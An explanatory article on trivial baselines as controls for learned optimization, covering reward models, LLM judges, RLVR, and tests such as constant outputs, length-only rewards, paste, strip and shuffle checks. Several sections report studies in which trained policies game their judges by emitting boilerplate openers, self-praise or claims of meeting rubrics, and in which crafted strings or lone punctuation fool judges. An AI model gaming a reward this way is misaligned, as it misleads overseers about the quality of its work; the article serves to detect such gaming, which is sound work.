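# Trivial baselines as controls for learned optimization: does a reward gain come from more than surface features?

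## What does a trivial baseline test?

In machine learning, a trivial baseline is a method too simple to have the ability a researcher wants to measure, run on the same test as a learned method. One example is a program that answers "C" to every multiple-choice question. If it scores nearly as high as a trained model, the trained model's score is poor evidence that the model understands the questions. Such comparisons matter most when a method learns by maximizing a score, because training then keeps any change that raises the score, whether or not the change involves the skill the score should reflect.

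Such a procedure is a learned optimizer. It uses feedback from a score to change a model's weights (the numbers inside a neural network), a prompt's wording or a program's code so that the score rises. The term can also mean, more narrowly, a neural network that outputs another network's weight updates, as in *VeLO* (2022) and *Celo2* (2026), but the broader sense applies here.

### How a score drives learning

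In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is usually the prompt and the action is the whole response, so the policy gives every possible response a probability. Each response also has a reward, which is a number, and training makes high-reward responses more likely.

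That number can come from a reward model, a second model that developers train on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one the higher number. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that people prefer the first response as exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)), where R1 and R2 are the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The data don't include people's reasons, so if people mostly picked the longer response, a reward model that mostly measures length will fit well.

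A judge does the same job without special training. It is a general language model prompted to score responses or choose between them. Lambert reprints the judge prompt from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation. The prompt includes instructions to ignore the length and order of the responses. Whoever wrote them evidently expected both to affect the judgments, and the instructions may not be enough to prevent that.

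For some tasks, a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that keeps the set-up above but replaces the reward model with a verification function. Lambert's example is the sum of the primes below 20, where the response ends with 77 inside a box. A short pattern-matching program (the answer extractor) pulls out the contents of the box, and the reward is 1 if they equal 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is a set of unit tests. Such checks are in some ways much harder to fool than a reward model, but an extractor that looks only inside the box gives a correct answer written outside it a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer.

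Most of the language-model work uses one of two training methods to turn rewards into weight changes. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses and compares their rewards with the predictions of a separate network, the value function. It makes responses that beat the prediction more probable and the others less probable. It also clips the ratio between new and old probabilities to a narrow band around 1. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that this clipping removes the incentive for large changes in a single update.

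Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value function. Instead, it takes several responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

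Prompt optimizers leave the target model's weights unchanged. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) describes a step that recent optimizers share, in which they generate candidate prompts, score each on validation questions and keep the best. Methods that evolve programs do something similar with code. In all these cases, the score is the only information about quality that the optimizer receives, so it cannot distinguish a lucky phrase from a better argument if both earn the same score.

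### The claim and its cheap rivals

Suppose a paper reports that training raised a model's score on a mathematics test from 40 to 60 and concludes that the model reasons better. A trivial baseline tests that inference, which assumes that 40 was a fair measure of the starting model and that a higher score on this test means better reasoning. If the paper credits its new method, it also assumes that the method's feedback produced the rise.

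Psychologists call the middle assumption construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. The concept was developed for traits such as personality that nobody can verify directly. One part of it, discriminant validity, requires that a test not also track unrelated things. A trivial baseline is a quick check of that requirement because it shows how the test scores something that certainly lacks the trait. Such checks are needed because researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as general capabilities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

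The assumption about the method's feedback has also caused problems before. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) list failure to identify the sources of empirical gains among four bad habits of the field. In their typical case, researchers credit a new network design for an improvement that came from careful tuning of settings.

Each simple explanation of a gain needs its own control, a comparison run that either applies only the suspected cause or removes only that cause.

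| Rival explanation | How it can raise the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Constant output | The scorer favours some phrase or answer whatever the question | Submit that one output to every question |
| Length or layout | Longer or tidier responses score higher with the same content | Reward length alone, or reformat the starting model's responses |
| Answer placement | The trained model puts its answer where the extractor looks | Mark both models with one extractor that finds answers wherever they stand |
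| Under-measured starting model | A poor prompt or unlucky sampling made the first score too low | Score the starting model again with a good prompt and enough samples |
| The act of training itself | Any round of updates strengthens habits the model already had | Train in the same way on random or wrong rewards |
| More tries | The method generated many candidates and kept the best | Let an untrained sampler generate and select at the same cost |

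These rival explanations challenge different parts of the claim. Constant output, length and layout raise doubts about whether the score tracks the ability. A starting score that was measured too low raises doubts about whether anything improved at all. Random rewards test whether the content of the feedback made any difference. If it didn't, the ability may well have improved, but the improvement can't be attributed to the reward.

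Answer placement is a little awkward to control for because the control can change both scores. Suppose a more careful extractor finds correct answers that the first one missed, raising the starting model's score from 40 to 53 and the trained model's from 60 to 62. The gain shrinks from 20 points to 9. The other 11 points are the format gain, the part of the reported gain that depended on where the answer appeared. Putting answers where software can find them is useful, but it is a different skill from mathematics.

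Extra attempts can raise a score without any learning. Suppose a model solves any given question with probability 0.4 and makes four independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%, so the score more than doubles if a checker can pick out the correct attempt. In practice the figure will usually be lower, because attempts are not fully independent and questions vary in difficulty. Still, this effect is why the comparison needs a matched budget, equal for both methods and measured in model calls, evaluations, tokens, computation or money. Chen makes the same point about prompt optimizers, whose reported gains may come partly from the optimizer's machinery and partly from a larger sampling budget.

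### The explained share

A control seldom reproduces all of a gain or none of it, so it helps to have a number for how much. The explained share is the control's gain over the starting point, divided by the learned method's gain over the same starting point:

explained share = (control − start) / (learned − start)

If the starting score is 40, a learned method reaches 60 and a control reaches 55, then the learned method gains 20 points and the control gains 15, or 75% as much. Only the remaining 5 points can still count as evidence for the claimed ability, and some other simple cause may explain them.

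The share exceeds 100% when the control beats the learned method, and falls below zero when the trivial change lowers the score. It is also unreliable when the original gain is small. On a test of 500 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. In the example above, moving the control by one standard error in either direction puts the share between 64% and 86%, which is a tolerable range. If the starting score were 40, the learned method scored 44 and the control scored 43, the share would again be 75%, but the same shift in the control would move it to 20% or 130%, even without counting error in the other two scores. For gains of a few points, the raw scores and their errors are more informative than the ratio.

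When several controls are run, the shares of the gain they explain need not add up to 100%. Suppose that, of the 20 questions (out of 100) that only the trained model gets right, the starting model would get 12 right with better answer placement alone and 14 with extra tries alone, including 8 that it would get right with either change. The shares are 60% and 70%, which total 130%, but together the two changes account for only 18 questions, or 90%. The shares can also add up to less than the combined effect. For example, longer reasoning may help only if the answer is also placed where the extractor can read it, in which case each change alone explains none of the gain but the two together explain a good deal of it.

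Epidemiologists have lived with a mirror image of this problem for decades. Their attributable fraction is the proportion of disease risk that would vanish if an exposure were absent. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that fractions worked out for one exposure at a time will usually sum to more than 100%. A heart attack that needed both high blood pressure and high cholesterol would vanish without either, so it counts against both. (An attributable fraction removes a cause and an explained share adds one, which is why the double counting in the mathematics example falls on questions that either change could rescue.)

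One remedy is to give credit to combinations. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* assigns weights to classes of jointly acting causes of disease, and the weights sum to exactly 100%. For a learned optimizer, researchers can similarly run the simple changes together as well as separately. Two changes require four runs, including one with neither. Testing every combination of the six rivals in the table would take 64 runs, so in practice researchers have to choose the combinations they suspect.

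Levine also warns that a broad enough definition of exposure can push an attributable fraction to 100% without teaching anyone anything. Being over 15 years old, for example, "explains" practically all breast cancer. A control can be too broad in the same way. If it combines a better prompt, a longer answer, a new extractor and fifty extra samples, it may match the learned method completely, but the reader won't know which change produced the gain. A control that matches 60% of a gain with one named change is often more informative.

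### What a match proves

When a trivial baseline matches a learned method, the learned method was not needed to reach that score on that test. The score therefore cannot be evidence that the method has an ability the baseline lacks. For example, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that a reward based only on response length reproduced most of the improvement they had obtained with learned reward models.

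A learned method can match a trivial baseline's score without using the same trick. Two students can both score 60, one by guessing from the style of the questions and the other by knowing the subject. For example, in natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On several popular datasets, a classifier that reads only the second sentence does far better than chance. Many researchers took this as a sign that models given both sentences were not reasoning about them either, but the classifier's score alone does not show that.

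Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model given the full input ignores the context. They rewrote the context in 600 examples from natural language inference (NLI) and a close variant, changing the correct label but leaving the baseline's partial input the same. A model that ignored the context would have kept giving the old label. Theirs gave the new label at least 75% of the time for every kind of edit except one, where it did so 42% of the time. They conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is an "agnostic" warning sign, meaning that the full model might be ignoring the context, but only a further test can show whether it is. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets and finds that some models do rely on the partial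 input, depending on the task and the data.

So if a trivial baseline matches the system's score, that score is no longer evidence of the ability, though the system may still have it. To find out, someone has to test the system on inputs where the trick and the ability give different answers, as Srikanth and Rudinger did with their edits.

If a trivial baseline fails to match the reward gain, that rules out only the surface feature it tests. For example, if a constant answer scores zero, constant answers can't explain the gain, but length, placement or another feature in the table still might.

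### Strong baselines and ablations

Papers use the word "baseline" for several different comparisons, and a good result on one is little evidence about the others. A strong baseline is the best existing alternative for the same job, and comparing against it shows whether the new method is worth using. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 articles that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid dynamics and claimed to beat a standard numerical method, and found that 60 had compared against a weak baseline. A trivial baseline would not have helped there, because the standard solver can solve the equations and the dispute was over which method solved them better.

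An ablation removes one part of the learned method to show whether that part contributes, given all the others. Lipton and Steinhardt want more ablations because papers often propose many changes at once when only one is responsible for the improvement, but they also say that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. Ablations can miss gains that come from surface features. If a model gained 20 points by writing longer answers, removing the penalty term or the value function one at a time may leave the gain intact or make training fail, and neither outcome would reveal that length was the cause. A run that rewards only length tests that explanation directly.

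Whether a baseline is trivial depends on the claim being tested. Sampling many answers from an untrained model and keeping the best is a trivial baseline for the claim that training added something, because it involves no training. It is not trivial for the claim that language models can solve the problems, because the untrained model is a language model and may solve many of them. A trivial baseline can also be an ablation. Chen takes StablePrompt, a prompt optimizer that trains its prompt generator with PPO, and freezes the generator while keeping the proposing, scoring and selecting. This removes one part of StablePrompt and leaves a prompt search in which the generator learns nothing.

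## Can one fixed phrase or constant answer earn the same score?

In the constant-output control, a researcher submits the same output for every test item and compares its average score with the floor, the score that an output containing no answer should get. The floor is a 0% win rate when a judge picks the better of two responses, and 1 on a scale from 1 to 10. On a four-option multiple-choice test with evenly spread answers, it is 25%, because always answering "C" is right a quarter of the time. Any credit the fixed output earns above the floor does not depend on the task.

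The result depends heavily on which constant the researcher tries. One string may earn nothing while another earns nearly full marks, so a low score rules out only the strings tested. Testing phrases that a model might write suggests whether an optimizer would find a high-scoring one. Searching for the highest-scoring string shows the most that a constant answer can earn.

### Constant answers on chat benchmarks

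Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested programs that always return the same text, which they call null models, on three benchmarks that developers use to compare chat models. A version of GPT-4 was the judge on all three. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge chooses between the model's response and one from GPT-4 for each of 805 instructions, and the main score is a win rate adjusted for length. Arena-Hard-Auto makes the same kind of comparison on 500 instructions. On MT-Bench, the judge scores answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10.

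Ordinary persuasion failed. Texts that praised their own accuracy and structure, or simply asked for a high rating, won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. A specially built string did far better, and an automatic search improved it further:

| Submission | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built constant | 76.8% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| The same constant after a search | 86.5% | 83.0% | 9.55 |
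| Best verified real model, October 2024 | 57.5% | 82.6% | 8.96 |

The researchers tuned the string on a handful of public instructions, none of them from the benchmarks. It also worked on hundreds of new instructions, as one would expect of a trick that doesn't depend on the instruction.

With this judge, then, a win rate of 86.5% is not evidence of ability on its own. The results are weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the string worked by making the judge misidentify which text it was grading, and a policy learning to write chat responses is unlikely to produce anything like it by accident. The persuasive texts are a better guide to ordinary training, and they scored almost nothing with this judge.

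Still, when one constant answer scores poorly, another may score well. When Zheng and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with two open models as judges, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, the hand-built string won only 2.9% and 0.4% of comparisons. After a longer search, new strings won over 95% with both judges. A learned optimizer also searches, with thousands of scores to learn from, so the best constant's score matters more than the score of the first one tried.

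### When the judge has the answer key

Grading should be easier when the judge can see the correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that receive a question, a reference answer and a response. The judge replies yes or no depending on whether the response matches the reference. Developers use such judges to provide the reward in RLVR when answers are too varied for a pattern-matching program to grade.

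The researchers submitted ten nearly empty responses to every question. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were openers such as "Thought process:" and "Solution", some of them in other languages. None contains an answer, so every yes verdict is a false positive. The table gives the average false-positive rate over the ten responses on two general question sets and three mathematics sets, which range from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME).

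| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% |
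| Multi-sub RM (trained verifier) | 0.1% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Master-RM-7B (trained verifier) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some individual responses passed more often than these averages. GPT-4o marked a lone colon correct on 24.4% of GSM8K questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet did so on 53.6% of MATH questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked "Thought process:" correct on 90.9% of GSM8K questions.

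The ranking of judges changes with the dataset. Claude 4 Sonnet looks nearly immune on the general questions but accepts more than a quarter of the empty responses on AIME, while GPT-o1 does best on AIME and worst on GSM8K. A good result for one judge on one dataset therefore doesn't carry over to other combinations, and a paper needs the control on the exact judge and dataset that produced its scores.

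The usual validation would not have caught the problem either. Researchers normally check a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on ordinary responses. Qwen2.5-72B does very well on that check, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But few ordinary responses consist of a lone colon, and an optimizer can move away from ordinary responses if others score higher.

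Some fixes had mixed effects. Zhao and colleagues asked judges to reason before answering and took the majority of five verdicts. This lowered the overall false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question and showing only the response and the reference answer worked much better in mathematics. The larger model's rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. This may be because a judge given the question solves it and accepts the response when its own answer matches the reference. On NaturalReasoning, where the reference may make little sense without its question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

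Their main fix was to train on more data. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers, had a model write step-by-step solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. A typical sentence is "To solve the problem, we need to find the sets", which opens a solution but gives no answer. Qwen2.5-7B trained on the combined data became Master-RM-7B, which accepts 0.1% of the empty responses overall and agrees with people about as well as GPT-4o does. Much of the improvement came from the older data, however. Multi-sub RM, the same base model trained on the 160,000 answers alone, accepts 1.1% overall. Adding the truncated answers mattered most for the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

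The newest general-purpose judges in that study date from mid-2025. For later ones, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured a related error on ordinary responses. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question, such as "states that the pH of pure water changes with temperature", and the judge decides whether the response meets each one. The paper used the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference. On medical questions, GPT-5 gave credit where the majority did not in 4.4% of its decisions, GPT-4o-mini in 10.3% and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 37.1%. The Qwen model was released well after GPT-4o-mini, so a later release date doesn't guarantee fewer errors. These figures also don't test fixed phrases, and a judge can do well on ordinary text and still accept a colon as an answer, as Qwen2.5-72B did.

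### How a policy learns boilerplate

Zhao and colleagues found the weakness while training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its output distribution moved sharply away from the starting model's. It had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution", which the judge marked as correct. The trained policy was itself giving a constant answer, so a fixed phrase would have explained close to 100% of its reward gain.

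A collapse that complete is easy to see. Boilerplate in otherwise normal responses is harder to notice, and to study it Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put a known bias into a judge on purpose. Their reward is

reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

where the clean score comes from an ordinary rubric judge and the bonus is 1 if the response contains a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features were particular words, blessings, self-praise and a fixed layout. Because the researchers recorded the two terms separately, they could see which one the policy was raising. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for medical advice (HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote). In six of the eight runs the policy learned the feature and the total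 reward kept climbing while the clean score stalled or fell.

The timing varied a great deal. On the instruction dataset, the policy began exploiting the favoured words around step 116 and self-praise only around step 478. A run that ended at step 300 would have looked free of self-praise, although the judge rewarded it throughout. The researchers link the timing to an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is the odds of finding the feature in a good response divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one. For the favoured words it was 1.09, so training that rewarded good responses also spread the words. For self-praise it was 0.53, so the same training discouraged the habit until the policy learned that it raised its reward. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only six runs.

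Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, observed the same habit without planting it. They first trained a small model to copy answers from a larger one that had seen the rubrics and been told to maximize the score. They then trained the small model with GRPO on science questions, using Qwen3-32B as the rubric judge. Its responses increasingly described an answer instead of giving one. Asked to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, it wrote that the derivation "is first presented", that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that the response met the rubric criteria. The judge scored this response 1.000. A second policy, trained from a different starting point, wrote out the formulas and scored 0.648.

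The habit also damaged the training signal. By step 600, all eight responses received full marks on 41.2% of questions, so GRPO had no differences in rubric score to learn from on those questions.

In another run, the researchers removed the instruction to maximize the score, and the policy learned a different kind of boilerplate. It produced outlines with directions to the reader, such as "provide a quantitative example" or "discuss the performance implications", and one of these outlines scored 30 out of 30. A fixed list of banned phrases is therefore a poor defence, because an optimizer can find another phrase when one is blocked.

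### Finding the phrases and pasting them

A researcher who has trained a model to write text for a judge can check for all this with saved outputs. The first step is to find the short phrases that the trained model overuses, by taking the share of its responses that contain each phrase and subtracting the starting model's share on the same questions. Wang, Shi and colleagues ran a similar check with a fixed set of keywords and phrases about rubrics, correctness and length, which flagged 75.2% of the first policy's responses at step 600 and 1.7% of the second's. Unlike a fixed set, comparing frequencies can reveal habits that nobody thought to look for.

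A phrase on the list isn't necessarily a fault. A medical model that often tells people to see a doctor if numbness develops may be giving good advice, and some HealthBench criteria reward such warnings. The relevant quantity is how many points the phrase adds when nothing else changes. The paste test measures this by adding the phrase to the starting model's responses and scoring them again. The formula for the explained share stays the same, with the pasted responses as the control. For most papers, this is a fairer control than a null model because it keeps the starting model's answers, which a constant would replace.

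Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model to write preambles, instructions placed before a question, so that another model's answers would score higher with the judge model Command R+. The answering model did not change. On MT-Bench, the preambles raised Command R7B's score from 7.29 to 7.93. The researchers also added stock text from earlier studies to untouched answers. A sentence claiming that most people would give the answer top marks brought the score to 7.32, an invented book citation to 7.40, and a phrase that other researchers had found by search to 7.41. The best of these gained 0.12 points, compared with 0.64 for the preambles, an explained share of about 19%.

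The test would have been stronger if it had added phrases that the trained system itself tends to use. The added text came from older attacks, so the result rules out those phrases but not stock phrases that the preambles may have taught the answering model to use. A paste test can also miss a phrase that raises the score only in certain contexts. For example, "The derivation above is complete" may help after a page of symbols but not after a two-line answer.

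### Stripping the phrases and shuffling the answers

In the strip test, a researcher deletes the listed phrases from the trained model's responses, scores the remaining text and measures how much of the gain is left. The result may differ from the paste test's, for the same reason that an attributable fraction may differ from an explained share. Deleting text can also leave broken sentences that lower the score, so it is worth deleting an equal amount of harmless text from the same responses for comparison.

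Wang, Shi and colleagues ran a similar test. They left the text unchanged but told the same judge to give no credit for bare claims of correctness and to quote supporting passages for each criterion about content. They regraded only the responses that phrase matching had flagged. The first policy's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404, or by about 0.57 per flagged response. Models that had only copied the larger model's answers reached at most 0.416 on held-out questions under the original grading. The 0.404 and 0.416 scores come from different sets of responses, and stricter grading might have lowered the latter too, but they suggest that little of the gain from reinforcement learning was real.

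The second policy's average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but the researchers regraded just 1.7% of its responses, so it could have fallen by no more than 0.017 even if all of those had dropped from full marks to zero. Showing that the stricter instruction doesn't lower the scores of honest answers would require regrading unflagged responses too. In their final comparison, the researchers did apply a strict grading procedure to every response, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the second training method still did better.

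Shuffling needs no list of phrases. The researcher pairs each response with a different question and asks the judge to score the mismatched pairs. Suppose the starting model scores 40 on its own questions and 5 after shuffling, while the trained model scores 60 and 17. Training then raised the score by 20 points on matched pairs and by 12 on mismatched ones. Those 12 points can't come from better answers to the questions. They could come from a stock phrase, length or tidy layout, and shuffling alone can't distinguish among these.

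Shuffling can miss a phrase that a judge rewards only when the rest of the response is on topic, because mismatched pairs would then all score near the minimum. Swapping responses between similar questions, such as two about drug doses, keeps them closer to the topic. However, the scores may then partly reflect real knowledge, since a sound general point about doses may earn deserved credit on both questions.

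### Asking another judge, and asking people

Pasting, stripping and shuffling all show what the original judge pays for. A different judge can show whether anyone else would pay for it. Alazraki and colleagues rescored the same kinds of response with three judges that had taken no part in training, and had experts rate the untouched and trained responses without knowing which was which:

| Evaluator | Untouched answers | With the searched phrase added | With trained preambles |
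|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ (used in training) | 7.29 | 7.41 | 7.93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 7.33 | 8.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 6.06 | 6.71 |
| Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 8.94 | 9.44 |
| Human experts | 6.22 | not rated | 6.24 |

Scoring with a second judge is a good check on the pasted phrase, which raised the score slightly with the judge used in training but lowered it with all three others. The trained preambles, however, raised scores with all three new judges, by 0.31 to 0.49 points. Taken alone, that result would look like a real improvement that held across model families. But the experts saw no difference, and the mathematics and reasoning answers did not become more accurate (45.9% were correct before and 44.2% after). Alazraki and colleagues suspect that the judges gave higher scores because of clearer headings and paragraphs. Language models share many preferences, so agreement among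 them is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges.

A general chat benchmark can also fail to show the damage. The score of the self-praising policy that Wang, Hao and colleagues trained on instructions fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on an instruction-following test. But on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares pairs of responses, the policy scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the starting model.

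The second judge's instructions also matter. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a trained medical model with its starting point, using their panel of three strong judges. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. A new judge using the same rubric would therefore have repeated the original verdict. The trained model's responses were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting element, so a model could gain points by adding material and lose very few by adding too much.

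Human ratings and checkable answers are the strongest of these tests because they don't depend on the judge's preferences. They are also the most expensive, and human raters share some of the judge's bias toward confident or well-presented text. It therefore helps to keep raters blind to which model wrote each response, as Alazraki's team did, and to include some questions whose answers a program can check.

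### Why new questions are not enough

Many papers use a different safeguard. They hold back some questions from training and score the finished model on those. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 questions with rubrics from scientific and technical documents and trained Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. On held-out questions, the same judge gave the starting model 26.1% of the available marks and the trained model 71.7%.

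Holding out questions shows that the model didn't simply memorize answers to the ones it trained on. It can't detect a fixed phrase, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose the judge adds a bonus b whenever a stock phrase appears, as in the planted-bias experiment, and training raises the share of responses with the phrase from p₀ to p₁. Then

average gain = gain in quality + b × (p₁ − p₀)

The last term doesn't depend on the question, so it is as large on new questions as on old ones. If a phrase earns a bonus of 0.5 and goes from appearing in no responses to appearing in 90% of them, the held-out score rises by 0.45 with no change in quality. The reported rise is almost exactly that size. The match is a coincidence of round numbers, not evidence that this model learned such a phrase, but the held-out score would look the same whether the gain came from a phrase or from better responses.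 Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that judge-specific reward hacking remains possible because they used one judge family throughout.

The independent evidence comes from four tests with checkable answers. The trained model gained 0.9 points on GSM8K, 2.8 on MATH, and 8.7 and 8.1 on two versions of GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. A phrase that pleases a judge can't produce those gains. But they come from a single training run, and the smaller GPQA version has only 198 questions, so 8.1 points is 16 more correct answers. The starting model scored 25.2% and 24.2% on GPQA, about what always answering "C" would earn on four-option questions. Either the model could do no better than guess, or the scoring missed some of its answers. The tests suggest that the model did improve somewhat, but they are too different from the rubric questions to show how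 much of the 45.6-point rise was real.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly used GPT-4o-mini both to supply the reward in training and to score the final models on HealthBench. Their best method beat a simpler judge-based reward there by up to 31% in relative terms. On the smaller GPQA set, which needs no judge of quality, the advantage was 7%. They shuffled the GPQA answer options and averaged ten runs, so a model that always chose the same letter would have scored near 25%.

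Mahmoud and colleagues later trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and scored them on held-out questions using both GPT-4o-mini and the three-judge panel. In medicine and science, GPT-4o-mini's score rose steeply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The researchers also checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited at each checkpoint. All three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits early in the medical run and 65% by the end. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

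## How much of a gain do length and layout buy on their own?

Length has been studied longer than any other surface feature, and a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues is still a good example of how to measure its effect. They used Llama-7B, which is small by today's standards, so their percentages apply to the reward models of that time, but their controls would work on any policy.

They started with versions of Llama-7B that already followed instructions, trained a reward model on each of three preference datasets, and used PPO to increase the reward of the models' responses. WebGPT has long answers to general questions, with preferences from human raters. Stack has pairs of answers from technical forums, with the more upvoted answer preferred. RLCD has dialogues in which a language model wrote both replies, with prompts that made one less helpful than the other. PPO raised the reward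 on all three datasets, but it also raised the average response length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

### Comparing responses of equal length

To separate the two changes, the researchers sorted both models' responses into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards within each bucket. Their non-length reward gain is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of responses in each bucket:

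non-length gain = sum over buckets of (share of responses in bucket) × (trained average − starting average)

Suppose both models get a reward of 0 for short responses and 1 for long ones, and that the starting model writes long responses 10% of the time and the trained model 90% of the time. The average reward rises from 0.1 to 0.9, but the models' rewards don't differ within either length bucket, so the non-length gain is zero.

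| Dataset | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Non-length share | Same share with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% | 15% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% | 19% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% | 57% |

On WebGPT and Stack, the trained model's responses were so much longer than the starting model's that few length buckets held many responses from both. The researchers therefore repeated the training with a stronger KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from the starting model's. The last column gives the results. The stronger penalty kept more responses at comparable lengths. On WebGPT the share rose to 15%, but the total gain was much smaller (0.20).

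Stack's share is higher partly because its starting responses were already close to the maximum length, so the policy had little room to earn reward by writing more. Technical questions may also depend more on things other than length.

### Training on length alone

The bucket comparison concerns the reward, but the trained policies had also won more comparisons with the starting model. The judges were 12 simulated annotators, built by prompting OpenAI models. To find out how many of those wins length could produce, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula:

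R*(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

Here len(y) is the length of response y and L is a target length, which was 156 tokens on WebGPT. A response of 156 tokens earns a reward of 1, and responses of 78 and 234 tokens both earn 0.5. The wording of the response doesn't affect the reward. As a second control, without any training, they sampled eight responses from the starting model and submitted the longest. The table gives win rates against the starting model, with average lengths in brackets.

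| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length reward without the KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Measured from the 50% starting point, PPO with the length reward raises the win rate by 75% as much as PPO with the learned reward on WebGPT, 113% as much on Stack and 108% as much on RLCD. Each win rate is based on only about 500 comparisons, so the two kinds of PPO are practically tied on all three datasets.

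A preference for longer text does not fully explain the judges' choices on WebGPT and RLCD. On both datasets, the longest-of-eight control produced longer responses than the policy trained on length, yet won far fewer comparisons. Training on length must therefore have changed something else as well. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty caused this change. Repetitive filler would be improbable under the starting model and would incur a large penalty, so the policy may have had to lengthen its responses by describing things more fully. The run without the penalty fits this explanation, since its responses on RLCD grew to 163 tokens while its win rate fell to 51%. On Stack, every method had a win rate of 57–59%, so the extra length may have been enough there.

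The responses may still have got better. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy added only 18 tokens on average, and it may have improved in ways that almost any reward would have produced. Training with random rewards can test this.
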